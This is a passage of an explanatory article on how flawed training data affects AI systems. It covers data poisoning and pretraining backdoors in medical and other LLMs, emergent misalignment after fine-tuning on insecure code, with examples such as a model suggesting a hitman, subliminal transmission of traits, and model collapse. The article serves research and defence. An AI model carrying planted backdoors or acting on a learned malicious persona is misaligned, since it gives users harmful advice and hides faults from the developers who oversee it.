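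The altered models scored about as well as unaltered ones on all five medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A model can give bad advice on one subject and still score well if few of the questions cover that subject. Neither changing the prompts nor further training the models to follow instructions removed the harm. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical article from August 2026, concludes from the study that hospitals should not treat benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

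### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Since the New York group could not rely on the model to be correct, they checked its answers against a separate source, a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug linked to a disease by the word "treats". Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether a validated graph contains the relationship the answer asserts. If the answer claims that a drug treats a disease and the graph has no such link, the program flags it.

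This resembles an expert system's knowledge base, placed after the LLM to screen what it writes. NYU Langone, the group's hospital, describes the method as interpretable, an advantage it shares with expert systems. It works with any LLM because it needs only the text of the answer. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models.

That figure means the program misses about one harmful passage in twelve. Its usefulness also depends on how often it flags correct passages. Suppose 1 passage in 100 is harmful and the program wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 10,000 passages, it would flag about 92 harmful ones and 990 correct ones, and a doctor who saw mostly false alarms might soon ignore the flags.

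The graph also has the limits of a knowledge base. Someone has to keep it up to date, or it will reject new treatments and approve abandoned ones. It can check only the relationships it represents, and it has difficulty catching advice that is wrong because something is missing. If an LLM repeated MYCIN's advice on cholera, the graph would probably approve it, because tetracycline does act against the bacterium.

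### A false rule in a knowledge base

Dilution does not protect an expert system either. If someone slipped a false rule into MYCIN's knowledge base of almost 500 rules, it would take full effect the first time a patient met its conditions. Adding thousands of correct rules on other diseases would not weaken it. One false rule would be enough, whereas the LLMs needed more than 100 planted documents before they changed.

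The main difference is how easily people can find the fault. A physician could read 500 rules in a few days. If the false rule affected a patient's treatment, MYCIN could also show the rule's conditions and conclusion in its explanation. A false rule that looked reasonable might still escape notice, but anyone who spotted it would know which line to delete.

The 13-billion-parameter model's training text would fill about 155 million documents as long as the planted ones. Reading one a minute without stopping would take almost 300 years, and only about one in 620,000 would be a planted document. Programs can search much faster, but they must be told roughly what to look for. After training, finding and removing the fault is much harder than deleting a rule from an expert system.

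Poisoning is also hard to detect from a model's ordinary behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of their outputs when the trigger was absent. The largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% on a set of benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean version.

### Larger models, harder behaviours and later training

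The 250-document result comes from models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are much bigger. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern continues as models grow, or whether it holds for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Anthropic also argues that getting chosen text into a developer's training data has always been harder for attackers than writing enough of it.

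So far there is no reason to expect size to protect a model from poisoning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on partly harmful data, and the larger ones generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. Larger models tolerated random strings and shuffled pages better, but the spare capacity that lets them absorb junk without harm may also let them store a planted pattern intact.

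The number of poisoned documents needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a different behaviour by fine-tuning a model of 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the behaviour did not take hold with fewer than 750.

Developers also train a model further before they release it, and Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through a realistic version of this. They tried a simple version on the models that switched to German, fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and longer fine-tuning cut it almost to zero in Pythia. This fits the explanation above, since the planted behaviour weakened once other examples contradicted it. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to remove, while a developer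 who doesn't suspect a backdoor would include examples that contradict it only by luck.

Two studies from 2026 report different results on whether larger models retain more of what was planted after further training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted text made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. After ordinary training in following instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tracked a triggered behaviour, planted at a share of 0.1%, through three later stages of training, and suggests that larger models retain it better.

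The difference may come from the kind of behaviour planted. Later training includes plenty of ordinary conversation, which could shift a general preference between two famous companies but is unlikely to contain a rare trigger. Graf and colleagues also kept the planted share the same across model sizes, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as their smallest, yet the preference was about equally strong in both before the later training. Plenty of other text about well-known companies competes with the planted claims, so the share may matter after all. The effect could also have reached its maximum, at least at the higher shares.

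## Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Models trained on the planted documents learned the fault those documents contained, such as producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Fine-tuning can also produce a fault that appears nowhere in the data. In February 2025, researchers reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazi ideology and give violent advice.

### From insecure code to hostile answers

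*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work in *Nature*, describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers were only code, with no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies it but also lets everyone with access to the computer change the copy.

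On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the strong reading of GIGO would predict. The group then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and removed incoherent ones. About 20% were harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In examples from Betley and colleagues, the model suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. The group calls this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

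The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. It also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the group picked the eight questions afterwards because they elicited interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards. By contrast, models that the group fine-tuned to accept such requests complied with them but did not become hostile in general.

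### The same code, requested for teaching

In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for code with security flaws, for example to use in teaching. A model fine-tuned on this set did not develop similar behaviour, and neither did one fine-tuned on secure code.

The code was equally flawed in both sets, so the flaws alone cannot explain the hostile answers. The requests differed, which changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it. Giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful, but giving it to someone who wanted a working program, without saying so, looks like sabotage. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content.

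The same material can therefore be garbage in one data set and harmless in another, which is a problem for GIGO. The pneumonia records showed that data quality depends on how people use the data, and here it depends on a sentence or two placed before each example.

### A character behind the answers

Fine-tuning on material other than insecure code can also have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write right and wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the right answers did not. For example, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

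Wang and colleagues at OpenAI explain this by personas. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers and characters, and a model has to be able to imitate them to predict it well. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code may then strengthen a malicious character the model can already imitate, instead of teaching it a habit limited to code.

A variant of the bank's simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a program gives a harmful response with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where

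s = −4 + u + v on programming requests, and
s = −4 + v on all other questions.

The parameter u represents a habit confined to code, and v represents a character that affects everything. Both start at 0, so the rate of harmful responses is 1.8% everywhere. Each example of insecure code raises u and v by the same amount, because both are part of the sum. When the program writes insecure code 80% of the time, u and v are each about 2.7, and harmful responses to the other questions have risen to 21%. The −4 is an invented starting value that puts this result near the observed 20%, but the other answers would get worse with any starting value, even though no training examples are about them.

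The same arithmetic explains the teaching control, in which the user asks for insecure code. A program that follows instructions might supply it 95% of the time before training, and each training step is small when the program's probability is already close to the label. Raising 95% to 97% adds less than 0.3 to v, so harmful responses elsewhere rise to 2.3% at most.

Wang and colleagues looked for something like v inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second learned system that breaks down a model's internal activity into features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable kind of text. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models and artificially strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. Ten strongly influenced misalignment, especially one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made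 the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour followed. Some models that reason in writing before they answer also referred to a "bad boy persona" after the researchers rewarded them for wrong answers.

Other groups have found similar features, though with less clear boundaries. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 features that had increased most and the 200 that had decreased most, and reports that most had no evident connection with harm. Among those that did, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play had grown stronger, while those for empathy, refusal and the model's identity as an assistant had weakened. A feature found in a misaligned model might, however, be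 a product of the training rather than a cause of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, then testing its influence against random directions of the same kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Both results support the idea that fine-tuning draws on something the model had already learned in pretraining.

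Developers can also use the toxic persona feature as a warning sign. Its activity separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes rose before the test answers showed any harm. But developers need to have built the autoencoder and know which feature to watch.

### Prompts that limit the spread

If a request for insecure code prevents the wider damage, developers could add such a request on purpose, a method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every fine-tuning example and leave it out when people use the model. The instruction accounts for the bad answers, so training is less likely to change the model's general character. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, inoculation cut the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to about 3%.

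*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time* (October 2025) tests the reasoning on harmless traits. The researchers fine-tuned a model on playful, brief answers, using prompts that asked for brevity. Without those prompts, the fine-tuned model was almost as playful as one trained in the usual way, but hardly any briefer than before. The more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the less of that trait the training added, which is consistent with the small steps in the example above.

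The trait is still there, however. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the inoculated models behaved well by default but readily became hostile again when told "You are evil". Even the instruction "You write secure code" brought back some of the hostility, though it asks for the opposite of the fault in the training data.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds the same weakness in two other remedies: mixing harmless examples into the data and fine-tuning on good conduct afterwards. All three lowered the rate of misaligned answers on standard tests, but a cue in the prompt could still set off the full range of bad behaviour. The treated models resemble models with a backdoor, except that nobody planted it or knows all its triggers.

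The share of bad examples matters more here than it did for the 250 planted documents. Betley and colleagues cite a finding by Wang's group that at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code before emergent misalignment appeared. This is probably because harmless examples also affect how the assistant treats its users. But if dilution leaves misalignment that appears only with a hidden trigger, 75% may only be the share at which it appears without one.

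### Replications in other models

In 2026 Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 openly available models, using 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete. They compared each model with a version of itself fine-tuned on secure code, to exclude the harm that fine-tuning does in general. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the 12 open models did so in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

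After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, by contrast, all 12 models scored worse on the same sentences. This is less surprising, since several of the sentences concern people's safety, as the medical advice did. Truthfulness on unrelated questions, a better test of how far the damage spread, fell in seven of the 12. Insecure code therefore seems to be a weak trigger of broad damage in most open models, and bad advice a stronger one.

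Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. In five of seven insecure-code runs that ended in misalignment, the last saved copy that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart had already learned at least 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-parameter model that early stopping was unlikely to work, since the skill kept improving while misalignment grew. The two groups used different models and tests, and a difference too small to be statistically significant may still be real. With medical advice, early stopping never both kept the sentence scores intact and let the model learn 90% of the task.

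Minor features of the data can also change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning and then seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Much of the recovery came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. This calls for some caution about the earlier report by Wang and colleagues that 200 harmless examples fully restored a misaligned GPT-4o, though the setups differed.

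*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds that they range from hardly to very susceptible. The two newest were the least affected, but age did not consistently predict susceptibility among the others. Two models also lost more than five percentage points of general ability, so some of their bad answers may have been incompetent rather than hostile.

### Traits hidden in numbers

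A reader who knew what to look for could have found the flaws in the insecure code. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe training data in which inspection reveals nothing wrong. They call this transmission of traits subliminal learning, and first reported it in 2025.

The basic experiment uses two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a teacher and a student. The researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They take 30,000 of its replies, discard any that contain something other than correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000. They fine-tune the student on these without the owl instruction. Asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, the student names the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction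 have no comparable effect.

Harmful traits pass from teacher to student in the same way. The group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Betley's insecure code and had it write numbers, then removed every reply containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining replies gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. The rate was below 1% for students of teachers trained on secure code or on the teaching version of the insecure code. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer and no sign of ill intent. About 8% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

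Several results suggest that the numbers didn't contain the trait as a code that people overlook but a model can read. When the researchers put the same examples into the student's prompt instead of training on them, its preference didn't change. A model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. The strongest evidence is that the trait usually failed to pass between different models. The one exception was between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

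### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that a shared starting point is enough for some transmission. The proof is short for a model that only multiplies its inputs x by its parameters θ and adds up the results, giving an output θ·x. Teacher and student begin with the same θ. Learning to prefer owls changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d, so on any other task x, its output now differs from the student's by d·x. Training the student to match that output changes its parameters by η(d·x)x. How far this change points in the same direction as the teacher's is given by

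η(d·x)x · d = η(d·x)².

A square can't be negative, so whatever the task, imitation never moves the student away from the change that the owls caused, and it moves the student some way towards that change unless d·x is exactly zero. If the student's starting parameters are different from the teacher's, the gap between them is much larger than d, and what the student learns mostly reflects that gap.

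The full theorem covers neural networks of any design, but only for a single, very small step of training on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered numbers. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect, so it cannot explain why the owl preference rose to 60% instead of 13%. A test on a small network suggests that the effect can be large. The researchers trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student only to copy some of the teacher's unrelated extra outputs on images of random noise. When the student started from the same parameters as the teacher, it learned to recognise digits well without seeing any digits or their labels.

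This result is consistent with the weak reading of GIGO. The student's inputs include its starting parameters as well as the numbers, and together they contain information that the numbers alone do not reveal, much as an encrypted file is unreadable without the right key. The result is harder to reconcile with the strong reading, because the numbers have no visible flaw.

### Subliminal learning in later studies

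Independent groups have confirmed the effect but found it uneven. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced it in Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. After training on numbers from a teacher told to prefer Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. Three animals became less popular after training on numbers from teachers told to prefer them. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. A simple statistical test for telling a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

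*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in open models to the fine-tuning method, LoRA, which saves computing power by freezing the model's own parameters and training a small add-on of limited rank. In Qwen, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with an add-on of rank 32, but only to 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, and largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing.

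This makes accidental transmission less likely, but "artifact" may be too strong. The digit experiment used an ordinary small network rather than an LLM with an add-on, and the theorem doesn't depend on LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the explanation covers the original results. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight of the new tasks it tried, although in one, a preference for whales was transmitted almost perfectly and a preference for giraffes was not transmitted at all.

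The finding that teacher and student must share a starting model has held up better. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transmission between Qwen and another open model, OLMo, in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that even a skill can pass this way. A student trained on a teacher's answers to general instructions improved by up to 32.5 percentage points at counting letters in words. A student from a different model family did not improve, though it learned the skill easily when trained on it directly.

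*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can reduce the effect by keeping the student model close to its starting point early in fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues recommend recording which model produced a dataset, because reading the data may not reveal the fault.

### Distant effects in an expert system

A wrong rule in an expert system can also have effects far from its own subject. Suppose the loan officer's rules first classify an applicant as reliable or unreliable, and 50 other rules about overdrafts, credit cards and interest rates use that classification. If someone adds a mistaken rule that tenants are unreliable, tenants will get worse terms on everything. As with v in the earlier example, one change to the classification affects many decisions.

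But a person wrote and named the conclusion that an applicant is unreliable. A clerk who asks why a tenant can't have an overdraft will see that the system classed him as unreliable because he rents. She can trace this back to the mistaken rule, and deleting that rule repairs all 50 decisions. OpenAI's researchers had to train a second system to find the toxic persona, and then work out what it stood for from the text that activated it.

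An expert system's errors are also limited to what its vocabulary can express. No mistake in the loan rules could make the program recommend a hitman, just as MYCIN's rules could not refer to death. An LLM has learned from pretraining to write about almost anything, so a fault in its general character can show up on any subject.

Subliminal learning has no obvious counterpart in expert systems. A bank that copied another bank's rules on car loans would copy any mistakes in those rules, but not the other bank's mistakes about mortgages. The copied rules might clash with its own, as Yu feared when a newcomer wanted to add rules to MYCIN, but a programmer could still read both sets of rules.

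## Models trained on the output of models

In the experiments on subliminal learning, a student model learned from a teacher's output in only one round of training. If each student then teaches the next, errors can build up even when the first model has no unwanted trait and its training data were accurate. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

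In the simplest case, a program fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those heights most probable. The centre of this curve is the average height, and its variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance from that centre. The program then draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits a second curve to those alone, and repeats the process.

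On average, each curve has 0.99 times the variance of the one before. This part of the loss comes from the estimator, which uses squared distances from the sample's own average. A sample lies slightly closer to that average than to the true centre, so the estimate comes out too small. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 corrects this and keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. This second loss comes from sampling errors, which multiply from round to round. With 100 draws, the estimated variance is typically about 14% too high or too low. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the variance, so a typical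 run loses about 1% per round and has about 36% left after 100 rounds. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. With maximum likelihood, both losses apply, and a typical run has about 13% left.

The centre also drifts, by roughly 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) after 100 rounds. Random errors in labels cancelled out because many examples reflected the same truth, but here each round builds on the previous round's output, errors included, so the errors add up.

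Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% and the centre stays the same, heights more than one original standard deviation from the centre become about three times rarer, and those more than two away almost 50 times rarer. With words the loss is permanent, because a word that doesn't appear in one round has a probability of zero in the next. If a word occurs λ times in a large original text, the chance that it has disappeared after k rounds is about e^(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ).

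| Occurrences in the original text | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically never | less than 0.01% | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds before a bell curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so with a million heights per round, collapse would take on the order of a million rounds. But a word that occurs only once can disappear in the next round, however long the text is.

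### Ten generations of a language model

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) was the first prominent demonstration of the effect in language models. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens in the collection, the fine-tuned model generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process up to generation 9. In one version they kept none of the original text after the first round, and in the other they mixed in a random 10% of it each round.

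Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. Later models trained without any of the original text lost between 20 and 28 points of that improvement, while keeping 10% of it made the loss minor. Even the worst models still predicted Wikipedia better than a model with no fine-tuning, but their text could be absurd. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches, and the generation 9 model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models produced more of the text that was most probable under the first model, and also more passages that the first model would almost never have written.

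OPT-125m is very small, and generating its text with beam search probably sped up the decline. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling in proportion to the probabilities, so the search method, as well as chance, made the text less varied each round. A low temperature has a similar effect, and it improved the chess models because the uncommon moves were mostly scattered mistakes. The uncommon sentences in an encyclopedia, however, include much of what makes it useful.

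### Adding new text to the old

In the harsher version of that experiment, each new dataset replaced the last. On the web, though, old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. The models had 9 million to 125 million parameters and were trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Even the original stories were machine-written, by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

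When each new model's stories replaced the previous set, loss rose every round for every model, and it rose faster at a lower temperature. When the group added the new stories to all the earlier ones, loss stayed level or fell. The larger quantity of text does not explain this, because models trained on a purely machine-written dataset that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

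The group also proved that, for linear regression, accumulation keeps the error bounded. The idea is easier to see with a plain average. Suppose the average of the original measurements misses the true value by e₁. The program then generates an equally large batch around that estimate, and chance moves the batch's average by a further e₂. If the new batch replaces the old one, the next estimate misses by e₁ + e₂, the one after by e₁ + e₂ + e₃, and so on. When the errors are independent and of similar size, the expected squared error of the nth estimate is n times that of the first. Statisticians knew about the first step before anyone spoke of model collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) cites a 2020 result that estimating from one round of synthetic data doubles the variance.

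If the batches accumulate, the second estimate averages a batch that misses by e₁ and one that misses by e₁ + e₂, so it misses by e₁ + e₂/2. The third misses by e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. Each round makes up a smaller share of the data than the last, and its effect on the squared error shrinks with the square of that share. The total is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the original if each round's data replaces the previous data, and 1.63 times if it is added to the previous data, even though real measurements then make up only 1% of the total.

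A bounded error can still be large. If all 100 batches had been real measurements, the squared error would have fallen to a hundredth of the original, or about 1/160 of the error with accumulated synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much larger error than the same amount of real data would give. The accumulating chain has collapsed under that definition, though not under Gerstgrasser's.

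Such disagreements are common. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 earlier papers. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on deleting all data after each round, and that developers who add synthetic text to a growing stock of real text will not see catastrophic failure. They do expect models to lose rare material, but say that nobody knows how much or how fast. Some of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their paper is not an independent assessment of it.

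Other theorists are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. The error can still be bounded, as the plain average shows. Suppose one batch in every thousand comes from a model that is always wrong by the same amount. As the data grow, the random error shrinks towards zero, but a thousandth of the model's error remains. The average therefore stops improving, though the remaining error may be too small to matter.

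### How much of the web is machine-written

Developers who train on recent web pages will take in a good deal of text from earlier models. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program on pages from Common Crawl, the archive that Mohri and colleagues used. In a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. The program flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the 10%. By early 2026 it flagged about 9% of pages on .com sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

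In the July sample, the share was more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That figure is less certain because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, says these are not a random subset. Other counts are broadly similar. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that about 35% of new websites were wholly or partly AI-generated by mid-2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite found mainly AI-generated pieces made up 48% of new articles within two years of ChatGPT's release, and the share has stayed around half since early 2025.

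These figures describe how machine-written text is adding to a much older stock, but they don't show how training on it affects a model. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied that effect in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on natural web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that an LLM had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers, and the rest was new "textbooks" that the LLM wrote from keywords or outlines.

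With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone had no such advantage, and textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. For a 1-billion-parameter model, a mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds did not. Rewritten pages probably did better than textbooks because they keep the content of their source, while a textbook written from a few keywords can contain little beyond what the LLM had already learned.

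The ordinary pages were unfiltered, so some of the gain from rewriting may come from tidying up. The study also covers only one round, which does little harm in the bell-curve example. It shows that a large share of machine-written text need not damage a model, but it does not show what ten rounds would do.

There is little evidence either way on whether models in public use have begun to collapse. Kang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that catastrophic failures were not yet widespread. Schaeffer and colleagues believe that models are already losing diversity, but fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more alike, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether that or training on model output was the cause. The training material is measurably changing. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on web pages with known dates, em dashes had become about twice as common since 2023, and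 sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as common. Future models will learn from pages where both habits are more common than they would be in human writing alone.

### When a checker selects the output

A model can also improve by training on its own output, provided something separates the good output from the bad. Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 programs for a set of exercises and 300 of them are correct. Fine-tuning it on all 1,000 would mostly teach it to continue as before. If the developers first run tests that every correct program passes and only 2% of the wrong ones pass by luck, they keep 300 correct programs and 14 wrong ones, so about 96% of the new training examples are right. The 96% follows from the formula that Mohri and colleagues gave for web filters, with P = 0.3, a = 1 and b = 0.02. A model fine-tuned on these examples should write correct programs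 more often, so the next round would start with a higher share of correct programs.

Each round's output is better than the last, but the weak reading of GIGO still holds because the tests are an additional input. Someone who knew what the programs should do wrote the tests, and each pass or fail adds information that the programs alone did not contain. In the data processing inequality, X therefore has to include the tests as well as the model.

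A proof verifier, a slightly different kind of checker, is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It needs no knowledge of the particular theorem. It contributes the rules, which people wrote, and the computing time spent trying many proofs and rejecting most of them. The inequality does not account for computing time, so it does not rule out this kind of improvement either.

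A checker can select only from what the model produces. If a model finds a certain proof once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts have a 1% chance of yielding anything to train on. Selection can also make rare skills rarer. A model that attempts two exercises 100 times each might solve the easy one 90 times and the hard one once. Fine-tuning on all 91 solutions would mainly train it on what it could already do. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a comparable result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in which fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data reinforced the model's strong skills and weakened its weak ones. Developers could limit this imbalance by keeping only a few solutions to each exercise.

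The model also learns the errors that the checker misses. Suppose the tests never try a negative number, and 50 of the 700 wrong programs fail only on negative numbers. Leaving aside the lucky passes, the tests now keep 350 programs, and those 50 are 14% of the programs kept, up from 5% of the original 1,000. Later rounds will not remove them, because they pass every time. The model may eventually pass all the tests while one in seven of its programs still fails on negative numbers, and the score would not show this. A checker that looks only for correct answers would also miss the hidden traits that passed from teacher to student through correct mathematics solutions.

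### Expert systems with a loop

An ordinary expert system is safe from collapse because, like a test suite or a proof verifier, it applies fixed rules. Its conclusions about one case do not become rules for the next, so its knowledge base changes only when somebody edits it.

An expert system could have the same problem if its builders derived new rules from its own decisions. Suppose the bank adds a component that searches the loan system's past decisions for patterns and turns them into rules. Because of the mistyped 4%, the system has refused nearly everyone with a car loan, so the component writes a rule that refuses anyone with a car loan. When the programmer corrects 4% to 40%, the refusals continue because of the new rule.

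The programmer can still find and delete the new rule, but when a word drops out of the text in a chain of LLMs, there is nothing to search for. The surest repair is to retrain on text from before the chain began. This requires a saved copy of that text, which Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading AI developers already have.

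## False facts given to a finished system: Robodebt and medical chatbots

A system with sound rules or good training data can still receive a false fact about a case, as MYCIN would if a laboratory misread a stain. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government made decisions from false facts on a large scale in a debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme used only simple arithmetic, so its fault is easy to trace.

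### How Robodebt created false debts

The Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

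Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefit. The tax office correctly records $26,000 for the year, and the scheme credits her with $1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. These two figures are invented, but the real rules also reduced benefits as earnings rose. She correctly received $600 a fortnight. On an income of $1,000 she would have been entitled to only

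600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $200,

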